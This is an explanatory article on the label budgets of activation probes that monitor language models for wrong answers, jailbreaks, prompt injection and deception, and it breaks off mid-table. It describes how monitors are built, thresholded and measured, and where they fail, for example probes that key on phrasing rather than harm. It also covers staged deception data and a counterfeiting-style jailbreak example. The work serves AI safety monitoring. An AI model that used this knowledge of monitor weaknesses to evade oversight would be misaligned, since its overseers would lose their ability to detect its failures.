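# How Many Labelled Examples an Activation Monitor Needs

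## What an activation monitor is and what its labels are for

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while reading a prompt or writing an answer. It raises an alarm when they resemble the activations that accompany a failure, such as a wrong answer, a jailbreak (a prompt built to get a model past its safety training) or an attempt to deceive the user. The monitor learns to recognise a failure from labelled examples, which are pieces of text that someone has marked as showing the failure (positive examples) or not showing it (negative examples). A builder can assemble a million labels for some failures but only a handful, or none, for others. When labels are this scarce, the label budget (all the labelled examples available for every purpose) limits what anyone can build or check.

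### From an activation to a score

Suppose a user asks Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, for the capital of Australia, and the model answers that it is Sydney. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and carries each token through a stack of 80 layers. At each layer it holds a vector of 8,192 numbers for each token, and that vector is the token's activation at that layer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of this model for monitors that flag conversations where a lot is at stake. A probe is a classifier trained on such vectors while the model itself stays unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

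score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, and the vector w holds 8,192 weights, one for each entry of h. The product w·h is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by its weight. The bias b is a number added to that sum. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any total z to a number between 0 and 1, so that 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes 0.95 and −3 becomes 0.05. If w·h + b is 1.2 for the Sydney answer, the score is 0.77.

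Training finds values of w and b that give positive examples high scores and negative examples low ones. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is −ln(score) for a positive example and −ln(1 − score) for a negative one. A positive example that scores 0.77 therefore gets a penalty of 0.26, and one that scores 0.05 gets a penalty of 3.0. The score may not be an accurate probability, even though it looks like one. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated, which is one reason not to set the alarm threshold at 0.5 by default.

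The method comes from Alain and Bengio (2016). In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, they fitted linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, because measuring with them did not affect the network. Researchers later applied probes to language models and then to monitoring. Anthropic tested classifiers that reuse a model's own activations to catch instructions for biological weapons, and Google has since deployed probes in Gemini against cyber misuse. Part of their appeal is that they need little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway.

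### From many tokens to one score

The formula gives a value for each of the many tokens in an answer, so the builder needs a rule for combining these values. For example, in an answer of five tokens, w·h + b might come to −2, −1, 3, 0 and −1.

| Rule | What it does with the five values | Combined value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Keeps the value at the final token | −1 | 0.27 |
| Mean | Averages all five | −0.2 | 0.45 |
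| Maximum | Keeps the highest | 3 | 0.95 |
| Moving average, then maximum | Mixes each value half and half with the running average (which starts at 0) and keeps the peak | 1 | 0.73 |
| Attention | Averages with learned weights, here 0.65 for the third token and 0.09 for each of the others | 1.6 | 0.83 |

The attention rule needs a second weight vector, which determines how much each token counts, so the same labels have more to pin down. (For the mean, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average the activations first and apply the weights once. With a linear probe the arithmetic comes out the same.)

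Which rule works depends on where the failure appears in the text. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, and McKenzie and colleagues got their best results on that task from rules that use every token. Using the last token alone gave consistently poor results. Averaging dilutes the signal from a harmful request buried in a very long prompt, so Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used rules built on the maximum in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

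Probes also differ in how much of the model they read. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) compares a probe that reads one layer at the last token with a probe that reads all layers at every token and keeps the maximum of the smoothed scores. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the single-layer probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

### The three jobs of a label

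A probe becomes a monitor once it has a threshold, a score above which it triggers an alarm. The alarm can block the answer or send the conversation to a slower but better checker.

So labels have three uses. We use them to fit the probe, which fixes w and b. We also use them to set the threshold, by counting the false alarms and catches each candidate value would produce, and to test the finished monitor, by estimating how well it will do on new text. Each use needs its own examples. A probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns in its training examples, so its scores on them overstate how well it will do on new text. Similarly, a threshold chosen because it did well on one set of examples will look good when tested on that same set. Kramár and colleagues share no prompts between their training, validation and test data, and they draw the validation data, on which they set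 thresholds, from a different distribution than the test data.

Choosing a layer or a probe also uses up labels. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) chooses the layer for each probe on held-out examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) sets aside 50 examples from each of three datasets to pick the best of many candidate probes, and does not reuse them for evaluation. In a label budget, such examples belong with those used to set the threshold, because they can no longer serve as a clean test.

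A claim such as "32 labels suffice" can therefore mislead, because it nearly always counts only the labels used for fitting. Wu and Wei train probes on as few as 32 labels but test each one on 36,000 labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues use as few as 32 examples from the setting where the monitor will run, in addition to a large synthetic training set, and the matching test sets hold 4,408 labelled conversations. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trains on 10 to 590 synthetic examples, but for high-stakes conversations uses another 1,908 labelled examples to decide when to stop training and 4,408 for the test.

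This doesn't make the small numbers wrong. The research question is how performance changes with the number of training labels, and measuring that well takes a big test set. But if a team has only 32 labels in total and uses them all to fit the probe, it will have none left to set the threshold or test whether the monitor works.

### Measuring a monitor: ten scores by hand

Suppose a test set holds ten answers, four wrong and six right, and the probe scores them as follows.

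- Wrong answers (positive): 0.92, 0.81, 0.64, 0.35
- Right answers (negative): 0.70, 0.48, 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.08

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. Four positives and six negatives make 24 pairs. The positives at 0.92 and 0.81 each score above all six negatives, the one at 0.64 scores above five, and the one at 0.35 scores above four. The positive therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5, while a value near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups but ranks them in reverse. Wu and Wei report the probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC, or 0.125 here.

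AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but the two quantities a user of the monitor will notice do. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that raise an alarm, and the detection rate (often called the true-positive rate, or recall) is the share of failures that do. With the threshold at 0.5, three of the four wrong answers and one of the six right ones raise an alarm, which gives a detection rate of 75% at a false-positive rate of 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then catches only two of the four wrong answers. At 0.33 it catches all four, but two of the six right answers raise false alarms. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

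The tolerable false-positive rate is often around 1% or lower, because most traffic is harmless. At 1%, a million harmless messages a day would produce 10,000 false alarms. A high AUROC does not guarantee that a monitor will catch many positives at such a low rate. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91 across their test datasets, yet the best one caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. The ten-answer test cannot measure performance at 1%, because with six negatives the smallest false-positive rate above zero is 17%.

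### Where the labels come from

Labels for wrong answers come from an answer key. The builder has the model answer questions whose answers are known and marks each mismatch as a positive example. A database of facts can also supply labels in bulk. Wu and Wei write out the entry that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army as a sentence, then make a false version by replacing the branch with "United States Marine Corps". The two sentences form a minimal pair, which means they differ only in the words that decide the label. A table lookup shows which one is true, so nobody has to grade them.

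Jailbreak labels come from collections of attacks. WildGuardMix, the public dataset that Oldfield and colleagues use, has about 86,800 training prompts, many of them adversarial, each labelled harmful or harmless. For their jailbreak data, Wu and Wei take harmful requests from 31 public sources, have Anthropic's Claude write a harmless twin for each, and put both into the same jailbreak wrapper. Both versions end with the same refusal, so the label records only whether the wrapper contains a harmful request, and a probe trained on it learns nothing directly about whether the attack worked. The negatives need as much care as the positives. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cybersecurity prompts closely resemble ordinary defensive work, and a monitor trained only on easy negatives will flag legitimate defensive work.

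When a monitor watches the model's answers as well as its users' prompts, it also matters who wrote the text. On-policy examples contain text that the monitored model produced itself. Off-policy examples, such as the Darnell sentences, contain text from a person, another model or a template, which the builder feeds through the model to collect activations. Off-policy text is easy to produce, so the builder can make as many positives as needed. But the model might never have written that text, and its activations while processing someone else's falsehood may differ from its activations while producing its own. On-policy positives avoid this problem, but to collect them the builder has to find cases where the model fails.

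Deception is the hardest case to label because the label depends on what the model believed and intended, which no answer key records. Researchers mostly stage deception. Natarajan and colleagues place the same factual statement after an instruction to play either an honest or a deceptive person, and label each copy by the instruction that precedes it. The statement is off-policy, meaning the model did not generate it, and they drop its last five tokens so that the probe cannot rely on whether the fact is true. Other researchers give a character in a role-play a reason to lie, or ask the model afterwards whether it lied.

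Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that such labels identify the behaviour people worry about, which is a model trying to create a false belief in order to achieve a goal. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may just be acting on reflex. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret agent who had to reassure the President about a security breach, it wrote its reply with stage directions, as in fiction, and it is unclear whom it was deceiving. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a rival model, it maintained this so firmly that its false statement about itself may have been sincere.

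Researchers can partly work around this in three ways. They can label answers using the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but they will then label as honest any deception the reasoning doesn't state. They can train a model to lie on purpose, but *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adds evidence that such models may not hold the beliefs they are supposedly lying about. They can also choose a narrower target. Von Klinski and colleagues count as a lie any statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They sample five such answers to each question and drop the questions where those answers disagree with the known truth. This gives usable on-policy labels for lies, but not for intent.

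Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on staged deception might also detect real deception. Testing this requires examples of real deception with trusted labels, so the shortage of such examples affects testing most. Developers can use staged examples to fit a probe and even set a provisional threshold, but a good score on more staged examples doesn't show whether the probe would catch a model that deceives on its own initiative.

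## Why a few examples can be enough

A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 weights, so twenty labelled examples are too few to determine them uniquely. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2020) shows that once the number of dimensions exceeds the number of examples by more than two, a linear classifier can almost always fit its training labels exactly, even if those labels are random.

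Yet such a probe can do well on new text, because training does not pick at random among the weight vectors that fit. The simplest training method subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples from the mean activation of the positive ones and uses the difference as the weight vector w. Research on language models often calls this a mass-mean probe. Its accuracy depends on how well that difference can be estimated from a few examples, and this can be worked out by hand.

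### From two averages to an AUROC

The calculation uses a toy model of the activations in which positive and negative examples are normally distributed around separate mean vectors. Within each class, the noise is independent across d dimensions and has a standard deviation of 1 in each. The two true means are a distance Δ apart, so Δ is the number of standard deviations between the classes. The builder has n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, all drawn independently.

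Averaging n₊ examples cuts the noise variance in each dimension from 1 to 1/n₊. When we subtract one average from the other, their variances add. So w is the true difference between the means plus an error whose variance is 1/n₊ + 1/n₋ in each dimension. Over d dimensions, the squared length of that error comes to about d(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). Only one of the d dimensions runs along the true direction, so when d is large the error is nearly perpendicular to it. The true difference and the error then form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle with w as the hypotenuse, and the squared length of w is about Δ² + d(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). If θ is the angle between w and the true direction,

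cos²θ ≈ Δ² / (Δ² + d(1/n₊ + 1/n₋))

To get the AUROC, score new examples along w. The average positive scores higher than the average negative by Δ·cos θ, and scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1. The gap between a random positive and a random negative therefore has mean Δ·cos θ and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the chance that this gap is above zero:

AUROC = Φ(Δ·cos θ / √2)

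Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With Δ = 2, d = 50 and ten examples of each class, cos²θ = 4/(4 + 50 × 0.2) = 0.29, so cos θ is 0.53 and the AUROC is Φ(0.76), or about 0.78.

The table gives more cases, all with Δ = 2. The values are calculated under idealised assumptions, not measured. In the last column, a 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average negative.

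| Dimensions d | Positives | Negatives | cos²θ | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 10% |
| 50 | 10 | unlimited | 0.44 | 0.83 | 16% |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 30% |
| 4,096 | 10 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.54 | 1.4% |
| 4,096 | 100 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 3% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 12% |
| any | unlimited | unlimited | 1 | 0.92 | 37% |

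Even a perfect direction reaches an AUROC of only 0.92, because the two classes overlap. The remaining probe error of 0.08 is a floor that more labels cannot lower. AUROC also understates the benefit of extra labels. Going from ten to a hundred examples per class raises AUROC from 0.78 to 0.90, but triples the detection rate at 1% false positives.

The formula gives a typical result, but individual probes vary with the examples the builder happens to collect. With ten examples per class in 50 dimensions, about two-thirds of probes would score between roughly 0.73 and 0.82. Someone with only enough labels to train one probe could get a result above or below the typical one.

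*Asymptotic Properties of the Misclassification Errors for Euclidean Distance Discriminant Rule* (Watanabe, Hyodo and colleagues, 2014) derives this classifier's error rate when there can be more dimensions than examples. Under the toy model's assumptions, the result becomes Φ(−Δ·cos θ/2), with cos θ as above. In the first row of the table, the probe would misclassify 30% of new examples, compared with 16% for a probe that used the true direction.

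### What makes ten examples enough

Solving the formula for the number of labels shows that reaching cos²θ = 0.5 takes 2d/Δ² examples of each class. With Δ = 2, that is 25 examples when d is 50 and 2,048 when d is 4,096. The number grows in proportion to d and falls to a quarter when the separation doubles. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (2019) derives the same proportionality to dimension from a general bound on how far training error can differ from true error.

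Separation matters even more than this suggests, because it also limits the AUROC that can be reached with any number of labels. With ten examples per class in 50 dimensions, the AUROC is 0.58 when Δ is 1 and 0.99 when Δ is 4. So a few labels suffice when the language model already separates the two classes along a strong direction and most of the noise is confined to few dimensions. The model has then learned the separation in pretraining, and labels are needed only to locate that direction.

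Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, found this pattern in image-recognition networks. They trained a classifier to tell apart two kinds of object that were new to the network, such as coatis and numbats, using one, two or five pictures of each. The classifier averaged the examples of each kind and assigned a new picture to the nearer average. This worked very well on the activations of a trained network and poorly on those of an untrained one or on raw pixels. Common alternatives, including support vector machines, did no better. A related formula with more terms than the one above predicted the error well across pairs of objects. The experiments used images rather than language-model failures, but the activations came from a real network and did not have to fit the toy model's assumptions.

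However, Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, prove that a closely related classifier can do no better than random guessing even when the true means would separate the classes perfectly. Each coordinate of the two averages may be accurate, but the small errors add up over thousands of coordinates. The 4,096-dimensional rows of the table show the same effect.

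### Which dimensions count

A real activation has thousands of entries, but its noise is not equally strong in every direction. The result of Watanabe and colleagues also covers this case. The AUROC formula keeps its form if d is replaced by an effective dimension, which is the sum of the squared noise variances in all directions divided by the squared noise variance along the true difference.

Suppose that 50 directions have noise variance 1, the remaining 4,046 have variance 0.01, and the signal lies in one of the 50. The effective dimension is 50 + 4,046 × 0.0001, or about 50.4, so a probe with 4,096 weights needs about as many labels as one with 50. If one more direction had a variance of 100, it would add 10,000 to the effective dimension, compared with about 0.4 from all 4,046 low-variance directions, and the total would exceed the number of entries in the activation.

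Li and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that few-shot learning works better when activations vary along many dimensions. They measure dimension by the participation ratio, which is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances, and they compare cases with the same total noise. If a total variance of 50 is spread over 500 directions instead of 50, each direction has a variance of only 0.1, and the sum of squares falls from 50 to 5. In the toy model, by contrast, each extra dimension adds one unit of noise to the total. Both results follow from the same arithmetic, so the number of dimensions means little unless we know how strong the noise is in each.

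### What extra negatives are worth

Negative examples (harmless text) are usually plentiful, while positive examples (failures) are scarce. The formula depends on the class sizes only through 1/n₊ + 1/n₋. With ten examples of each class, this sum is 0.2. Unlimited negatives would remove the second term and halve the sum to 0.1, the same value that twenty examples of each class would give. In this model, extra negatives therefore help at most as much as doubling both classes. The AUROC in 50 dimensions rises from 0.78 to 0.83, and only more positives can raise it further. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found an average gain from many negatives when they had one to ten positives.

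The doubling limit applies to the difference of means, which uses negatives only to estimate their average. A method that also uses negatives to identify noisy directions could gain more.

When there are far fewer positives than negatives, a natural threshold, the point halfway between the two class averages, is biased against positives. The average of ten positives contains much more noise than the average of a thousand negatives, and that noise makes the positive average look too far away from every new example. Watanabe and colleagues give the size of this bias and subtract it before classifying. With Δ = 2, d = 50, ten positives and a thousand negatives, the bias is large enough to put the average positive on the wrong side of the threshold. It shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect AUROC, and a builder who looks only at AUROC will not notice it.

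### Regularisation

Most builders fit a logistic probe, which uses a sigmoid and a cross-entropy loss, rather than subtracting averages, but the two methods are closely related. Training starts at w = 0, where every example scores 0.5. The first gradient step therefore adds each positive example's activation to w and subtracts each negative example's, all with equal weight. If the classes are the same size, this step is along the difference of the two means.

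Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the training objective. The usual form, called ridge or L2, is proportional to the squared length of w. When the penalty is strong, w never gets far beyond that first step and keeps nearly the same direction. Without a penalty, if the probe can separate its training examples, its weights keep growing and its direction settles on the one with the widest gap between the classes. That direction fits both the real difference between the classes and the chance noise in the training examples.

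The best penalty strength depends on the noise and on class balance. Wang and Thrampoulidis prove bounds for two noise cases and check them in simulations. When no direction is much noisier than the rest, a stronger penalty always helps, and simple averaging beats every other setting. When one direction is far noisier, averaging is not the best choice, and sometimes using no penalty is better, because averaging ignores how noisy each direction is, while a lightly penalised probe can learn to put little weight on the noisy one. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) confirms that for normally distributed classes, an infinitely strong penalty is best if the classes are equal in size, but a finite one is best if they are not.

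Results from language models are also mixed. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared probes that separate factual from hallucinated answers, on three language models and three datasets. Most of the signal lay along the difference of means, but scoring along that direction alone gave an average AUROC of 0.834. A logistic probe reached 0.928 without regularisation and 0.952 with a strong penalty. Each dataset had at least 4,000 examples, so regularisation helped even with thousands of labels.

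The gap between 0.834 and 0.952 arises largely because the noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. Linear discriminant analysis, the classical remedy, gives noisy directions less weight by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the noise covariance matrix. But with fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Shrinkage solves this by pulling the estimate towards a simpler matrix, and it brought the average to 0.920. A full correction can make the probe worse, however. When Lee and colleagues rescaled all directions to equal variance before fitting the logistic probe, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790, because the rescaling magnified noise in directions that had barely varied.

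With 200 labels or fewer, a probe restricted to three directions chosen for their relation to the label performed better than the regularised probe that used every dimension. The full probe was better from 500 labels on.

Fan and Fan recommend a different constraint, keeping only the coordinates where the classes differ most. This suits problems such as tumour classification, where a few dozen genes may carry the signal. It looks less promising for activations. When Lee and colleagues ranked neurons on five subsets of the data, only four neurons made the top twenty every time, and a hundred neurons picked at random still gave an AUROC of 0.840. The signal was spread across many neurons, so there was no small, stable set to keep.

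### Minimal pairs

A builder can also reduce noise before training by choosing minimal pairs as examples. Much of the variation between activations comes from topic, length and style. The two sentences of a minimal pair barely differ in these, so this variation mostly cancels when we subtract one sentence's activations from the other's.

Suppose the two examples in each pair share 90% of their noise variance. The error in w then has a tenth of the variance it would have with unrelated examples. Ten pairs in 50 dimensions give cos²θ = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.90, which would otherwise take a hundred unrelated examples of each class. The ceiling stays at 0.92, since new text does not come in pairs and its noise doesn't cancel. The real share of common noise depends on the layer and on how the builder writes the pairs.

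If the same kind of substitution produces every false sentence in a set of pairs, the difference of means will also include whatever is peculiar to that substitution. Adding more pairs of the same kind will reinforce it.

### Counting labels to measure a representation

If a probe needs few labels when a property is laid out clearly in the activations, then the number of labels it needs measures how accessible the property is. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn this idea into a score. In their setup, a sender must transmit all the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. The sender transmits a small first block uncompressed, using one bit per label when there are two classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next one, and repeat the process with larger and larger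 blocks. A label to which the probe gave probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one to which it gave 0.1 takes 3.3 bits. If the probe learns early, the remaining labels take few bits, so the total number of bits corresponds to an area under the learning curve, the plot of probe error against the number of training labels.

"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" tested description length as a score by training probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, it also gave each word an arbitrary tag, which a probe can only memorise. At the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the arbitrary tags also had a longer description length, at 302,000 bits compared with 173,000. High accuracy with plenty of labels can therefore come from the probe's own capacity to memorise, and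 description length helps detect this because it also reflects how many labels the probe needed.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that such a score still depends on dataset size. They propose choosing a target performance first and then finding the smallest number of labels that reaches it on average, which they call ε sample complexity. In the toy model with Δ = 2, reaching an AUROC of 0.85 takes about 29 examples of each class in 50 dimensions and about 2,400 of each in 4,096 dimensions.

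An experiment on handwritten digits shows why the target loss matters. With 60 labels, the best of three representations was a compressed code learned from the digits. With 31,936 labels, that code was the worst, and features from a network trained on photographs had the lowest loss. Those features reached the target loss after 3,395 labels, while the compressed code never reached it. With only 60 labels, the method used in the experiment can show only that all three representations need more than 60 to reach the target.

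The same reversal can happen when a builder compares layers or kinds of probe. For example, if one layer has Δ = 2 and 50 effective dimensions, and another has Δ = 3 and 4,096 effective dimensions, then with ten examples per class the first gives 0.78 and the second 0.59. With a thousand per class, the first gives 0.92 and the second 0.94. A builder with few labels may therefore choose the wrong layer by relying on a comparison made on someone else's large dataset.

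Whitney and colleagues also point out that processing an input can never add information about the label. Everything the activations contain about a prompt is already in the prompt, much as the enemy's plan is already in an intercepted coded message. The language model changes how many labels are needed to extract that information.

### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model assumes that a failure shifts activations along one direction. If half the failures instead shift them along one direction and half along a perpendicular one, the difference of means points halfway between the two, and the ceiling drops from 0.92 to 0.84. If all ten positive examples are of the first kind, the probe will do no better than chance on the second. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern. The directions they measured on three hallucination datasets were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine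 of 0.12. When they split one of the datasets by question category, the directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.85.

False cues are another danger. Suppose the positives in a dataset also differ from the negatives in some irrelevant way, such as who wrote them, and this cue separates the classes by 3 standard deviations while the failure separates them by 2. A probe trained on unlimited labels from this dataset would reach an AUROC of 0.99 on test data that contains the cue and 0.78 on data without it. More labels of the same kind do not help, since they only make the estimate of the wrong direction more precise. Some cues are easy to check. For example, Lee and colleagues scored answers by length alone and got an AUROC of at most 0.61, far below their probes' scores.

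The formula also applies only to independent examples from the same source as the monitored text. Ten variations on one template contain less information than ten separate cases, and the direction can change under distribution shift. In a small trial with 817 examples, Lee and colleagues computed the difference of means from answers supplied in pairs, on which their best probe scored 0.943. When they applied the difference of means to text that the language model had generated itself, the AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing.

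## Estimating the number of labels before collecting them

In the toy model, the number of labels a probe needs follows from the separation between the classes and the effective dimension of the noise, but a builder who has no labels yet knows neither. Wu and Wei instead measured learning curves for six kinds of failure on 20 language models, with 32 to a million training labels. They found two formulas that carry over from small models to larger ones, one for the error floor and one for the curve leading down to it. A builder can fit both on small models, which take less compute to run, and then estimate how many labels a larger model will need.

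### When the words give the label away

Wu and Wei first probed 26 public safety datasets, but most were unsuitable for tracing a learning curve. On 14 of the 26, they could also score a much simpler classifier that uses only the words a text contains, and its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. On half of these datasets, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, already reached an AUROC of 0.90 or more with 32 labels, which left little room for more labels to improve it.

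A high score from a classifier that uses only word counts does not prove that the probe relies on words too. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what probes rely on. Their probes distinguished harmful requests from ordinary ones with at least 98% accuracy. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these requests as harmful, with accuracy between 8% and 37%. When the researchers reworded the same innocent requests, accuracy recovered to 83% or more. The probes had largely learned how people phrase the requests in those collections.

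If 32 labels are enough on a public dataset, the dataset may be easy. A builder can check this in minutes by training a word-count classifier on the same examples. If that classifier performs nearly as well as the probe, 32 labels probably won't be enough for traffic in which harmless and harmful messages share a vocabulary.

### Six datasets of minimal pairs

To get harder examples, Wu and Wei built six datasets of minimal pairs.

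- **Truth** consists of the Bruce Darnell sentences and others like them, covering 37 kinds of fact.
- **Sycophancy** has a user assert one of these facts, truly or falsely, and an assistant agree in the same words either way. Agreeing with a false claim is the failure.
- **Policy violation** shows the same content with two clauses of a moderation policy, one that the content breaks and one that it does not.
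- **General harm** matches a harmful request with a harmless twin. One asks which printer turns out passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and its twin asks about "stage money" notes.
- **Jailbreak** puts such pairs inside 261 jailbreak wrappers, four of which encode the request, for example by replacing letters with digits.
- **Prompt injection** hides them in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page.

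The pairs are not perfectly clean. In the general-harm set, 13,896 more pairs had the word "never" only on the harmful side than only on the harmless side. A round of edits reduced that difference to 7,377, out of about 520,000 pairs. In the truth test set, spelling gives clues to the answer for two kinds of fact. For example, a given name often resembles the full name.

The 20 models are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Seven are Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the other 13 are from the Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 families. On each model, Wu and Wei trained the single-layer probe that reads the last token and the all-layer probe that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They ran each combination of model, task, probe and label count with three random draws of training examples.

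### The two laws

The first law gives the error floor, which in practice means the probe error with a million labels:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

N is the model's size in billions of parameters, A is the floor for a model with one billion parameters, and α sets how quickly the floor falls as models grow. For the all-layer probe on truth pairs in the Qwen2.5 family, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, so each doubling of model size multiplies the floor by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. Qwen2.5-7B has 7.62 billion parameters, so its predicted floor is 0.15 × 7.62^(−0.22), or about 0.10. The measured errors at a million labels ran from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest, and all were within 0.012 of the law's predictions.

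The second law describes the way down to the floor:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

D is the number of training labels, and 0.5 is the probe error from guessing. The fraction at the end is the share of the gap between guessing and the floor that remains. It equals 1 when there are no labels and shrinks towards 0 as labels accumulate. The constant B determines how quickly it shrinks, since the fraction reaches one half when D = B/√N. On truth pairs in Qwen2.5, B is 3,400.

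For the 7B model with 1,000 labels, √N is 2.76, so D√N is 2,760 and the fraction is 3,400/6,160, or 0.55. The probe error is then 0.096 + 0.404 × 0.55, or 0.32. The same calculation gives these values:

| Model | 32 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

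With 32 labels, then, the all-layer probe is close to guessing on a model of any size, but with 1,000, model size makes a large difference. The fraction depends on the number of labels D and the model size N only through D√N, so a model four times as large covers the same fraction of its distance with half the labels. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* also reports that larger models need fewer positive examples.

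In the last section, more dimensions meant more labels, and the activations of Qwen2.5-72B have 8,192 entries while those of the 0.5B model have only 896. In the toy model's terms, this result means that the larger model must offset its longer vectors by separating true from false statements more widely or by confining its noise to relatively few directions.

The square root is an empirical choice. Wu and Wei fitted a half-way point to each Qwen2.5 model separately, and these points scaled as model size to the power −0.51 (standard error 0.15). In the other four families, the best exponent on N in the second law ranged from 0.11 to 0.64.

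### From a target error to a number of labels

A builder usually starts from a target error E and wants to know D. Solving the second law for D gives

D = (B/√N) · (0.5 − E) / (E − E(N))

The next table compares the results with the measured label counts, again for the all-layer probe on truth pairs. Wu and Wei read the measured counts off each model's own learning curve.

| Model | Half-way point, law | Half-way point, fitted to this model | Labels for an error of 0.20, law | Labels for an error of 0.20, measured |
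|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 4,900 | 8,200 | 59,000 | 310,000 |
| 1.5B | 2,700 | 2,000 | 13,000 | 11,000 |
| 3B | 1,900 | 980 | 7,000 | 3,100 |
| 7B | 1,200 | 2,100 | 3,600 | 6,200 |
| 14B | 890 | 850 | 2,300 | 2,100 |
| 32B | 590 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 4,700 |
| 72B | 400 | 240 | 850 | 480 |

Wu and Wei report that the second law misses the measured probe error by 0.030 (root mean square) and by 0.115 at worst. Learning curves are shallow, so a small miss in the predicted error can mean a large miss in the predicted number of labels. The law's label count is within a factor of about two of the measured count for five of the seven models, but it is too low by a factor of 3.4 for the 32B model and 5 for the 0.5B model. The measured counts also don't fall steadily with model size, since the 7B model needed twice as many labels as the 3B model.

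Estimates get much less accurate as the target error nears the floor, because the denominator E − E(N) approaches zero. For a target of 0.12 on the 7B model, the formula gives about 20,000 labels. If the true floor were 0.01 higher, which is within the first law's margin of error, it would give 33,000. The measured error stayed above 0.10 even with a million labels, although the estimated floor of 0.096 suggests that 0.10 is just attainable.

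The first law does better on the coarser question of whether a target is attainable at all. Wu and Wei checked error targets of 0.15 and 0.10 for every task and Qwen2.5 size. In 80 of 84 cases, the law's prediction matched the measured curve on whether the all-layer probe could reach the target within a million labels. This may be the most valuable use of the laws for a builder, since reaching a target below the floor requires a different model or probe rather than more labels of the same data.

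### How much the task, the family and the probe matter

The constants above belong to one task. On Qwen2.5 with the all-layer probe, the six tasks differ enormously:

| Task | A | α | B | Labels for 0.15 at 7B | Labels for 0.15 at 72B | Labels for 0.10 at 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.41 | 112 | 330 | 36 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.41 | 1,326 | 1,400 | 440 | 780 |
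| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.19 | 111 | 1,600 | 79 | 1,300 |
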